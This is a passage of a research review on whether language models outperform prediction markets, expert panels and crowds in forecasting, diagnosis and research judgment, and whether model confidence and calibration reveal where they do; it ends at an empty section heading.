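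Thirty markets is a small sample for a whole subject, and the sports results especially may depend on a few surprising games. The scores are also probably out of date. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, and Wilson reported that by summer 2026 the best bots had almost caught up with Metaculus's professionals. The order of the subjects may change less than the scores, but nobody has repeated the test on newer models.

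### Data series, one-off events and conditional questions

As the dispute over ForecastBench showed, models have usually done better on questions about regularly updated data, where they can quickly calculate how often similar things have happened, than on questions about single events. But this only gives them an advantage over people who have not done the calculation. Traders in financial markets have the same price histories and strong reasons to use them, and all ten *TimeSeek* models did worse than Kalshi on financial questions. To judge where it beats the crowd, a model would therefore need to know whether the crowd has already used the data, as well as whether the question is about data.

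Model performance on one-off events is harder to assess because fewer of these questions have resolved. Good Judgment says its clients mostly ask about topics such as novel geopolitical scenarios and emerging risks, where data is thin or conditions are changing fast. In April 2026 it noted that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far were mostly those with the shortest time horizons and those built from data. A model's edge on a question about the next five years can't be measured until those years are over.

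In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. These questions are about how likely one event is if another happens, for example how a Democratic win in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander writes that the models seemed not to fully understand the concept. In November 2026 experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that models were probably still worse than top superforecasters. They would not guess whether models were better than an average smart person.

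Conditional questions often have no market price for a model to beat. Prediction markets seldom offer them, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition is not met. People who ask conditional questions also usually want to know about cause and effect, which is even harder to forecast. For example, a weak economy might help the Democrats win and then stay weak, so a Democratic win would predict a bad economy without causing it. Because nobody can rerun an election, researchers at the Institute are testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

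### Questions about AI progress

People and models have both underestimated AI's progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems that each came with a million-dollar prize. In September OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

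One surprise at 5% is weak evidence, but there have been many others in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Most forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. It did so in April. Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which was higher than most others predicted. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

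Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Some of these errors may be a single mistake counted several times. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the recent, faster progress would continue, so Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between that rate and the older, slower one. Anyone who did the same would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and long tasks together. Raising every forecast about AI would not have worked, because most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. Alexander notes that some experts do not think the field has a special forecasting problem.

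These questions are difficult for comparative self-assessment. A model that relies on the same published opinions and past trends as everyone else will agree with the crowd and be wrong with it. The model could be badly overconfident, and comparing its forecast with the crowd's would not reveal this.

### Where the crowd is biased

If crowds make predictable errors, a model might beat them by learning what those errors are. A team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University looked for such errors in 1,014,122 forecasts on resolved questions, covering 12 domains and ten years, from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold, which uses play money. The team's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that prices were highly calibrated overall. The version published in PNAS in October 2026, as quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), adds that closer analysis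 revealed systematic errors "in highly consequential areas."

The crowds overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which used data from Kalshi and Polymarket, found a different error, that political prices are often too close to 50%. Both findings imply that a candidate priced at 80% has a higher real chance than that. They conflict about a candidate priced at 20%, whose real chance is below 20% if prices are too close to 50% but above 20% if crowds underestimate election events. Both could be right on average, since politics includes more than elections and the studies draw on different sets of markets.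 But a model that had learned only that political markets are biased would not have enough information to choose whether to forecast above or below the market price.

The subjects where models beat the crowd are also not the ones where the crowd is known to be biased. All ten *TimeSeek* models lost to the market in politics and in science and technology, where these studies found the crowd to be biased. The models that beat the market did so in sports and macroeconomics, where the studies did not report a comparable bias. This comparison is rough because the subject categories differ between the studies and *TimeSeek* is small.

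This is not surprising, though, because correcting a modest bias improves accuracy only slightly. If a crowd gives 30% to events that happen 25% of the time, moving each forecast down by five percentage points lowers the Brier score by only 0.0025. A model would have to be nearly as good as the crowd in every other respect for that correction to make it more accurate overall. And once the bias is public, anyone can make the same correction without a model.

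### Why models might win where they do

Lee and colleagues suggest that models do well early because few people have traded by then. *TimeSeek* required only $5,000 of total trading per market, and half of the markets had less than about $35,000. On the first day, a price near 50% might reflect only a handful of trades, so a model that beats it might be outperforming only a few traders.

Several other results fit this explanation. FiveThirtyEight's advantage over Kalshi in 2024 was in House races that drew little money. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market consensus on questions from heavily traded markets. Even on those questions, combining the system's forecasts with the consensus improved on the consensus alone.

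Thin markets can be badly wrong. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* describes Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets of 2021, which averaged $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one market gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week of late December, and they did exceed it. But more traders might not have predicted Omicron either, and it is not obvious that a model would have.

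The PNAS study found good calibration after only the first quarter of a contract's life. Early prices could still be poor, because a crowd can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. NEWSru.co.il reports that accuracy rose later mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen, and a model could have an advantage at this early on. The first *TimeSeek* forecasts also came much earlier, at 1% of a market's life. Thin trading is the best supported explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Lee and colleagues do not report skill by trading volume, which would be the obvious test.

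A second explanation is that models collect public information that traders have not yet found. Claude's results support this. Just after the markets opened, it scored +0.167 with a search and about −0.02 without one, so its entire early advantage depended on what it looked up. But GPT-5.2 beat the market by more without a search (+0.125) than with one (+0.085). Across the ten models, searching raised the skill score by an average of only 0.06 at the first date, compared with 1.18 at the last, when every model still lost to the market. The skill score exaggerates that contrast because the market's late errors are so small, but the models still gained little from searching when they were most competitive. Halawi and colleagues also found that plentiful news did not narrow the gap with the crowd, which counts against this explanation. It probably holds for some subjects, such as macroeconomics,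 and not for others.

As a third explanation, Lee and colleagues suggest that models do worse on political and financial questions because these depend more on information that a web search cannot easily recover, such as what insiders know. This is plausible for financial markets, where searching made little difference on average, but it does not explain GPT-5.2's result in politics. If the important facts were private, a search would have found nothing useful and left the forecast roughly where it was. Instead, the model's error went from level with the market's to almost 50% higher when it searched, which looks more like a misreading of public news. The private-information explanation is still a guess, because *TimeSeek* does not test it directly by checking whether prices in the markets where models did worse had moved before the relevant news was published.

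## Do models beat expert judgment outside forecasting tournaments, and does their confidence mark where?

Researchers have also compared models with scientists and doctors on questions whose answers are already known. This lets them score hundreds of judgments at once, without waiting for events to happen. Models have beaten individual experts in several of these tests, sometimes by a wide margin. They have done less well against groups of experts, and on one recent test of research judgment they do little better than guessing.

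### Neuroscientists, one at a time

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists altered 200 abstracts to report a different result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases", and left the background and methods unchanged. The task is to tell the original abstract from the altered one.

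The 171 neuroscientists who took the test were right 63.4% of the time, while the models averaged 81.4%. People whose self-rated expertise on a question was in the top fifth did only slightly better, at 66.2%. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, the participants had an average of 10.1 years of experience and judged nine cases each. Every model beat the neuroscientists' average score, including some that were small for their time.

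Luo and colleagues measured the *perplexity* of each version, meaning how surprising the text is to the model, and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice instead of asking for a written answer. Accuracy fell sharply when the models were given only the sentences that differed, so their choices must have also depended on the background and methods.

BrainBench results are good evidence that models absorb regularities in a scientific literature, but weaker evidence that they can predict what a new experiment will find. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, which suggests that success on the test depends more on general pattern-matching than on anything like a scientist's reasoning. The test also gives models two finished abstracts to choose between, one of which is real, and a scientist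 planning a study has no such pair.

### One expert or several

The 63.4% figure is an average over people working alone. If eleven neuroscientists each had a 63.4% chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 82% of the time, which is as accurate as the models. Real experts share some of their mistakes, so a real panel would gain less, but a model that beats the average expert by 18 points can still have no advantage over a panel.

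*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested groups directly on 2,133 written medical cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on each other's cases. Each case's author supplies the correct diagnosis, and a panel of licensed professionals checks it before anyone else attempts the case. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most likely diagnoses.

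Single physicians left the correct diagnosis off their list in 49% of cases, and single models did so in 34% to 54%. Four of the five models did better than the average physician. But when Zöller and colleagues combined the lists of five physicians, the combined list missed the correct diagnosis in only 22% of cases, compared with 34% for the best model. The comparison with single physicians also somewhat favors the models, because physicians could enter as few as one diagnosis, while the models always gave five.

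The percentages Zöller and colleagues report also allow a rough estimate of how often the best model and a group of five physicians succeeded on the same cases.

| Who listed the correct diagnosis | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the physicians and the model | 59% |
| Only the physicians | 19% |
| Only the model | 7% |
| Neither | 15% |

Replacing the physicians with the model would lose the correct diagnosis in 19% of cases and gain it in 7%. The experiment did not test whether the model could identify that 7% in advance, because the models ranked their diagnoses without giving probabilities.

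Combining physicians and models worked without any such ability. Adding a model to a group of physicians improved the group's accuracy in nearly all cases, and adding one of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Halawi and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasting, where averaging a weaker system with the crowd slightly improved on the crowd alone. Combining helps in medicine because there are thousands of possible wrong diagnoses, and a physician and a model that are both wrong seldom choose the same one. A diagnosis that both put first is therefore more likely to be correct. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking for another physician's opinion only when the first physician and the models disagree, or when the physician is unsure.

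The cases were not a random sample of medical practice. The platform's editors may favour instructive cases and leave out both routine and very rare ones. Zöller and colleagues think the benefit in a real clinic would probably be smaller.

### Predicting social-science experiments

In social science, where researchers have compared models with pooled human forecasts from the start, the result is closer to a tie. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each version of a survey, then took the difference between versions as its prediction of the effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, which the working paper described as "equaling or surpassing" human forecasters.

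The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), makes the more modest claim that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Its predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies made public only after its training data ended, so it was not simply recalling the results. The correlations were lower for 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments at once, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

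A high correlation does not mean that the predicted sizes are right, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, so someone who used its figures without adjusting them could do worse than someone who used the experts' figures, even if GPT-4 and the experts ranked the treatments equally well. Claude had a similar problem in *TimeSeek*, where it was often right to expect more upsets than the market did, but its forecasts were much too far from the market price.

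The results also vary by type of experiment. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that GPT-4's correlations were low for field experiments, which take place in everyday settings, and for differences between groups such as men and women. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy, but the models did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. A user could use these categories to anticipate where a model will be inaccurate, but not whether experts would do better, because experts may find the same experiments hard.

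### Which research idea will work

Experts were poor at predicting the results of AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described pairs of competing ideas, such as two methods of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which idea in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They took the correct answers from published results. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs.

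| Judge | Correct, out of 45 pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a paper search | 29 | 64.4% |

Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores, and describe the result as a ceiling for human performance. That ceiling isn't high, since the best on each topic would have averaged about 69% if all 25 experts had flipped coins. Pooling the experts' answers could not have helped, because a majority vote only improves on its members when they are right more often than not.

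The model got seven more pairs right than the majority did. Two equally good judges whose mistakes were unrelated would differ by that much about one time in five. The model's 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much better evidence that it had some skill. But no experts judged the full set, and the 45 pairs were a harder selection, so the 77% cannot be compared with the experts' 48.9%.

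The skill came from training on 6,000 earlier pairs. Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with the same paper search, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better than guessing. The trained system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, so it probably had not just memorised the literature.

Models have since improved a great deal at a related task, choosing experiments when they can see the result of each one before proposing the next. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the model describes an experiment, a separate AI programmer runs it, and the model has 40 hours of computing time to reach the best score it can. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each of eight tasks, and their best attempt on each task set the standard.

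The best expert attempt used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is a stronger test than a comparison with the average expert, but the attempts were still by individuals. Most tasks had only two or three attempts, so the best may fall well short of what a team of experts would achieve by discussing each experiment. The tasks also give quick, measurable feedback, unlike much research.

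### When experts supply the answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment where no such feedback exists. Models saw two AI safety research proposals and had to pick the one an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each pair of proposals in the test, the answer key is the preference of a single researcher who reported strong confidence and scored the two at least two points apart. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person favored the same proposal 77% of the time. Before discussion and selection, researchers agreed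 only 53% of the time, so the test covers the unusual pairs on which experts tend to agree.

Fable 5's 60% is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 pairs would also be expected to score about 60%. The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested averaged 52%, and the models' scores varied about as much as chance would produce. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it reached 69% on pairs written for different research questions when it could see those questions.

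Fable 5 scored only 31% on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, when it could see the question. Its written justifications often relied on how well each proposal answered the question, although it was instructed not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised its score on these pairs to 47%.

None of the nine tested models released after Fable 5 did better. Kimi K3 came closest, at 59%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. A score below chance doesn't necessarily mean that a model's judgment is backwards, because four of the proposals appear in ten pairs each, and disagreeing with the researchers about one of them can lower a model's score by up to 11 percentage points.

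Even a reliable score below 77% would not show that a model is a worse judge of research. Suppose the researcher prefers the more valuable project in 70% of pairs, a model picks it in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model would match the researcher on only 66% of pairs, and a perfect judge would match on 70%. Other researchers who shared the first one's mistakes could score 77% despite being wrong much more often than the model. The test measures how well a model predicts expert opinion, which is useful for someone who wants a substitute for expert feedback, but it cannot show whether a model judges research better than the experts do.

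Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* has the same limit, to a greater degree. It tests whether models can tell when context makes a harmful-looking request safe. It counts a model as right only if it matches the majority of about 21 people, so every disagreement with that majority counts as an error.

The experts in Wen and colleagues' experiment show how far agreement and accuracy can come apart. Each expert's answers matched the majority of their group 75% of the time. If Wen and colleagues had used that majority as the answer key, the experts would have looked competent, and a model with better judgment would have looked worse. Scored against real results, the same majority was right less than half the time. (Part of the 75% is automatic, because each expert's vote counts towards the majority. Five people flipping coins would match theirs 69% of the time.)

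*TasteVal* does not establish that *TASTE* understates the models. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the two use different answer keys, but the tasks also differ, and choosing the next experiment after seeing the last result is easier to learn than judging a whole project from a page of text. The models' trouble with proposals for the same question is also a real fault by the standard they had been given. A LessWrong commenter suggests that neither side may have tried hard enough on *TASTE*. The commenter estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Finding out who judges proposals better would require carrying out the projects and comparing the results.

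### Where the models were confident

Of these experiments, only BrainBench has published figures on both a model's confidence and which questions people found hard. Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the gap in perplexity between the two abstracts, then sorted the questions by confidence and divided them into 20 groups. Accuracy rose with confidence for every model, so confidence helped to rank a model's answers by reliability. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, although a perplexity gap is not a probability.

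A model's confidence marks an advantage over people only if the questions that are easy for the model are not also easy for them. On BrainBench, a question's difficulty for a model correlated only weakly with its difficulty for the neuroscientists (0.15 on average, compared with 0.75 between models). If the model's accuracy rose with its confidence while people's accuracy barely changed, its lead over a typical neuroscientist was probably largest where it was most confident.

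This goes a little beyond the forecasting studies, where analysts used the market's price and age to identify the models' strengths. On BrainBench, a signal from the model itself may have helped identify them. That inference depends on the low correlation, which is probably an underestimate. Each question had fewer than eight human answers on average, so the measure of how hard people found it is noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Comparing people's accuracy with the model's in each of the 20 groups would be a better test. It still wouldn't show how the model compares with a panel, which might do well on the same questions.

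*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) weighted each person's and each model's answer by its confidence. Adding people to a team of models consistently improved the team's accuracy, even though the people were less accurate than the models. The method doesn't need information about which members are better, but each member's confidence must track its own accuracy, and different questions must be hard for different members.

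Most users cannot see a model's perplexity, because calculating it requires the model's internal probabilities, so they have to rely on the confidence it states. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides evidence on stated confidence from much newer models. Vivalt gave the models the plans of economics experiments, with no web access, and compared their predictions with results released after their training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had about 39% less squared error than a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers.

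For each effect, the models also gave a range that they expected to contain the result 80% of the time. About 80% of the results fell inside their ranges, and effects with wider ranges were harder to predict. A reader could therefore tell which forecasts to trust more. But the models were compared with simple rules rather than economists' forecasts, so the ranges cannot show where a model would beat an economist.

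## Does a model's ordinary confidence show where it beats people?

Models can usually estimate their own chance of being right to some extent, although they tend to overestimate it. Whether this estimate also shows where they beat people depends on which questions people get wrong, and models judge that poorly.

### How researchers measure confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it, usually as a percentage. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) calls this an explicit method and contrasts it with implicit ones, which infer confidence from how the model produces its answers.

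One implicit way to measure a model's confidence uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. If it gives 60% to "A" and 20% to "B" on a question with only those two options, its confidence in A is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Some commercial models do not provide these probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that they also become misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it will almost certainly write C next, even if its reasoning was weak. For the three models that allowed a comparison, verbal confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

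Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. If seven answers out of ten are the same, the confidence is 70%. This takes more computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will score 100%.

The way a model is asked for its confidence can greatly change the result. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 100 difficult factual questions. When the model gave its confidence along with each answer, it was 87% confident on average but right only 31% of the time. When it was asked only to estimate how many questions in a group it could answer, its estimates averaged 25%, and it got 36% right when it answered them separately. A high or low figure from one kind of prompt may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model.

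### How well models predict their own accuracy

Early results were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. Models could also estimate the probability that an answer they had proposed was true, and they did this better after seeing several of their own attempts. The researchers then trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the predictions were poorly calibrated.

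Later studies have mostly found overconfidence. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists see the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of a question without changing its type. They asked models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. The true chance came from actuarial tables. When the margin widened from one year to 20, the models' average confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, less than the true chance, which rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

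*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on questions about future events, using 300 Kalshi markets that closed in October and November 2025.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Share wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |
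| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |

Nel also reports that GPT-5.2 had by far the worst calibration error, but this is probably because it misunderstood the prompt. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer, then for the model's confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 answered no to 231 questions but gave only one confidence below 50%, so it seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer instead. Nel's calculation therefore treats a confident no as a confident yes. The figures in the table avoid most of this problem because they use the model's yes or no answer and how far its stated confidence was from 50%.

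Claude's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but on average it was only slightly more confident when it was right (about 75%, by implication) than when it was wrong (71.0%). Nel compared the models with actual outcomes and a fixed forecast of 40%, but not with Kalshi's prices, so the results cannot show where any model beat the market.

Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, found a similar problem in both people and older models. ChatGPT was well calibrated when predicting American football games, but neither its confidence nor people's was much higher for right picks than for wrong ones. Their figures imply that a right pick had higher confidence than a wrong one in only about 53% to 62% of pairs, excluding ties. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a later study by the same group, in which people lowered their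 estimates after finishing a task but the models did not.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, although most could rank the tasks better than chance. The researchers then offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying a dollar for a successful program and costing a dollar for a failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them.

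After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from accepting most of them to accepting about half, and its profits rose. It became more cautious overall but no better at ranking the tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. On longer software tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No people attempted the tasks for comparison.

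Newer models may be better calibrated, as Vivalt's results on economics experiments suggest, but even perfect calibration would leave the comparison with people open.

### Why perfect calibration is not enough

In an invented example, a perfectly calibrated model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions. It is 95% confident on the easy ones and 65% confident on the hard ones.

| Questions | Model is right | Crowd is right | Model's lead |
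|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | −2 points |
| Hard | 65% | 55% | +10 points |

The model is less accurate than the crowd when it is confident, and more accurate when it is not. A user who follows the model when it is confident and the crowd otherwise will be right 75% of the time, which is worse than always following the crowd (76%) or always following the model (80%). The best rule is to follow the crowd when the model is confident and the model when it is not, which gives 81%.

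In general, a calibrated model's lead is its confidence minus the crowd's accuracy on questions where it has that confidence. Confidence marks an advantage only if the crowd's accuracy rises more slowly than the model's. In the example, the model's accuracy rises by 30 points from hard questions to easy ones and the crowd's rises by 42, so the lead disappears. If both rose by the same amount, confidence would not help predict who was ahead. This may partly explain why, in a direct test on small open models, verbal confidence predicted wins over the consensus no better than chance.

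Which case applies depends on the questions. On BrainBench, the test of neuroscience abstracts, models probably had their largest lead where they were most confident. Forecasting looks more like the invented example. In *TimeSeek*, Claude did worst against Kalshi when traders were nearly certain, and a sensible model would usually be nearly certain on those questions too.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a case where confidence was useful despite being badly calibrated. The researchers generated yes/no reasoning questions unlikely to be in the models' training data. People were right 66% of the time and 70% confident on average. The five models, all from 2024 or earlier, overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points.

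People and models were uncertain about different questions, and their average confidence correlated at only 0.082. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy was about 25 points lower for each ten-point drop in confidence. By that estimate, these models were right at least 80% of the time when fully confident, but only about 55% to 61% of the time at 90% confidence, which is below the average person's accuracy.

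In a second experiment, participants could revise their answers after seeing a model's. They became more accurate after seeing answers the model gave with more than 90% confidence, but not after seeing those it gave with 80% to 90% confidence. The models' confidence therefore helped to show when their answers were worth following, even though the percentages were too high. But the experiment compared the models with individuals, and a majority vote among the same people could have been harder to improve on.

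FOReCAst (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), a test of 2,256 Metaculus questions, grades confidence in a way that would hide a model's advantage over the crowd. It derives the correct level of confidence from the crowd's last forecast. If the crowd gave 25% to what turned out to be the right answer, FOReCAst sets the correct confidence at about 27%. A model that was 90% confident in that answer then gets a squared error of 0.40, while a model that was 27% confident gets a perfect score. Yuan and colleagues tested small, old models, so the poor scores they found are weak evidence about current ones.

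### Can models judge what people find hard?

If a model could estimate the crowd's accuracy on each question, it could subtract that estimate from its own confidence to find its lead over the crowd. The best evidence on this ability comes from exams, because real students' results show how hard each question is.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from medical, English and college admission exams, together with the correct answers, and asked how difficult each question was. The rank correlation between the models' estimates and the actual difficulty for students averaged 0.28 (1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation). GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. On the medical questions, the average was only 0.13. The models agreed with one another more than with the students' results, and they generally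 overestimated how well students would do.

A model's own mistakes are a poor substitute for an estimate of how hard people find a question. On about 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest, more than nine in ten models answered correctly. Li and colleagues also found that the models' difficulty estimates barely predicted their own errors, with an average AUC of 0.56, which they interpret as a lack of self-knowledge. But the prompt asked the models to judge difficulty as a test developer would. A model could know its own weaknesses and still get a low AUC, because its weaknesses differ from the students'.

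Newer models still misjudge which questions people find hard. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. Of the 65 questions that were hard for students, GPT-5.4 labelled three as hard, 25 as medium and 37 as easy. The older GPT-4.1 labelled 28 as hard. A much smaller language model, trained on questions of known difficulty, agreed with the student results better than any of the chat models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have a "curse of knowledge" and judge questions that are easy for them to be easy for everyone.

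Some of GPT-5.4's errors would be simple to correct. It rated nearly every question easy, but its ratings still partly matched the true order of difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.40. Anyone with past student results could use them to lower its overall estimates of people's accuracy. That adjustment would not fix mistakes in how it ranked the questions, and GPT-4.1 ranked them better, with a correlation of 0.60.

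Overestimating people would make a model miss its own advantages. In the invented example, a model that expected the crowd to be right on 75% of the hard questions would defer to it and lose ten points of accuracy. Errors in estimating individuals' accuracy also grow when the model estimates a crowd's accuracy. Suppose 11 people answer a yes/no question and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 75% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 25% of the time if each has a 40% chance, so a 20-point error about individuals becomes a 50-point error about the group.

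### What models expect of other people

*Overplacement* is the mistaken belief that one outperforms others. It differs from ordinary overconfidence because someone can overestimate their own score and still be right about who will do better. Xu and colleagues cite the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy, who found that people tend to place themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people underestimate high scores and overestimate low ones, and do so more when judging other people's scores than their own.

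A model with the same bias would get the invented example backwards, even if its estimates of its own accuracy were only five points off. On the easy questions, it might estimate its own accuracy at 90% and the crowd's at 88%, when the crowd is actually more accurate. On the hard ones, it might estimate 70% for itself and 72% for the crowd, when the model is actually more accurate.

Xu and colleagues looked for overplacement in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. Each model read ten science questions and estimated how many it could answer, and how many an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person could answer. In separate prompts, the researchers assigned the model each of these roles and had it answer the questions.

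All three models expected experts to do well and laymen to do badly, but the models' accuracy was much the same in every role. Xu and colleagues describe this as overplacement towards experts and underplacement towards laymen. They measure it by subtracting the model's overconfidence about itself from its overconfidence about the other person. A positive score, which they call overplacement, therefore means that the model rated the other person too highly relative to itself, which is usually called underplacement.

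The measure also treats the model's score when playing a person as that person's real score. Suppose a model expects to get seven questions right itself, and expects an expert to get nine and a layman four. It then gets six right in every role. By this measure, it overrates the expert by two questions and underrates the layman by three, relative to itself. But if real experts get nine right and real laymen four, both estimates were correct. Without results from real people, the experiment cannot show whether the models misjudged them.

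Asking a model to play a persona measures its beliefs about other people only if it can answer as they would. Li and colleagues tested this by telling models to answer as weak, average or strong students. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, so the personas' answers were in effect the model's own. GPT-5 got 92.4% of the mathematics questions right with no persona and 91.4% as a weak student.

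A persona changes what a model says about difficulty. When Wang and colleagues told models to respond as a weak student, GPT-4.1 became much better at recognising hard questions and worse at recognising easy ones. Its overall ranking did not improve, so the persona mainly made it call more questions hard. GPT-5's ranking did improve, from a correlation of 0.38 to 0.50. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Llama and Claude stated different levels of confidence depending on the persona's race, gender and age, while their accuracy hardly changed.

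Asking a model directly how another person would do is a better way to find out what it expects, and Xu and colleagues did this in half of their experiment. Scoring that estimate requires real people's answers to the same questions. Comparing the model with a crowd also requires the crowd's combined answer, because the average person can be wrong on a question that the majority gets right.

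## What happens when a model is asked outright whether it will beat the crowd?

A user could show a model the crowd's forecast and ask whether that forecast or the model's own will do better, rather than infer an advantage from the model's confidence. Tiwari and colleagues asked four models this question. The answers predicted when a model would beat the crowd somewhat better than chance, but hardly better than the size of the gap between the two forecasts, which anyone can calculate without asking the model.

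### The direct test

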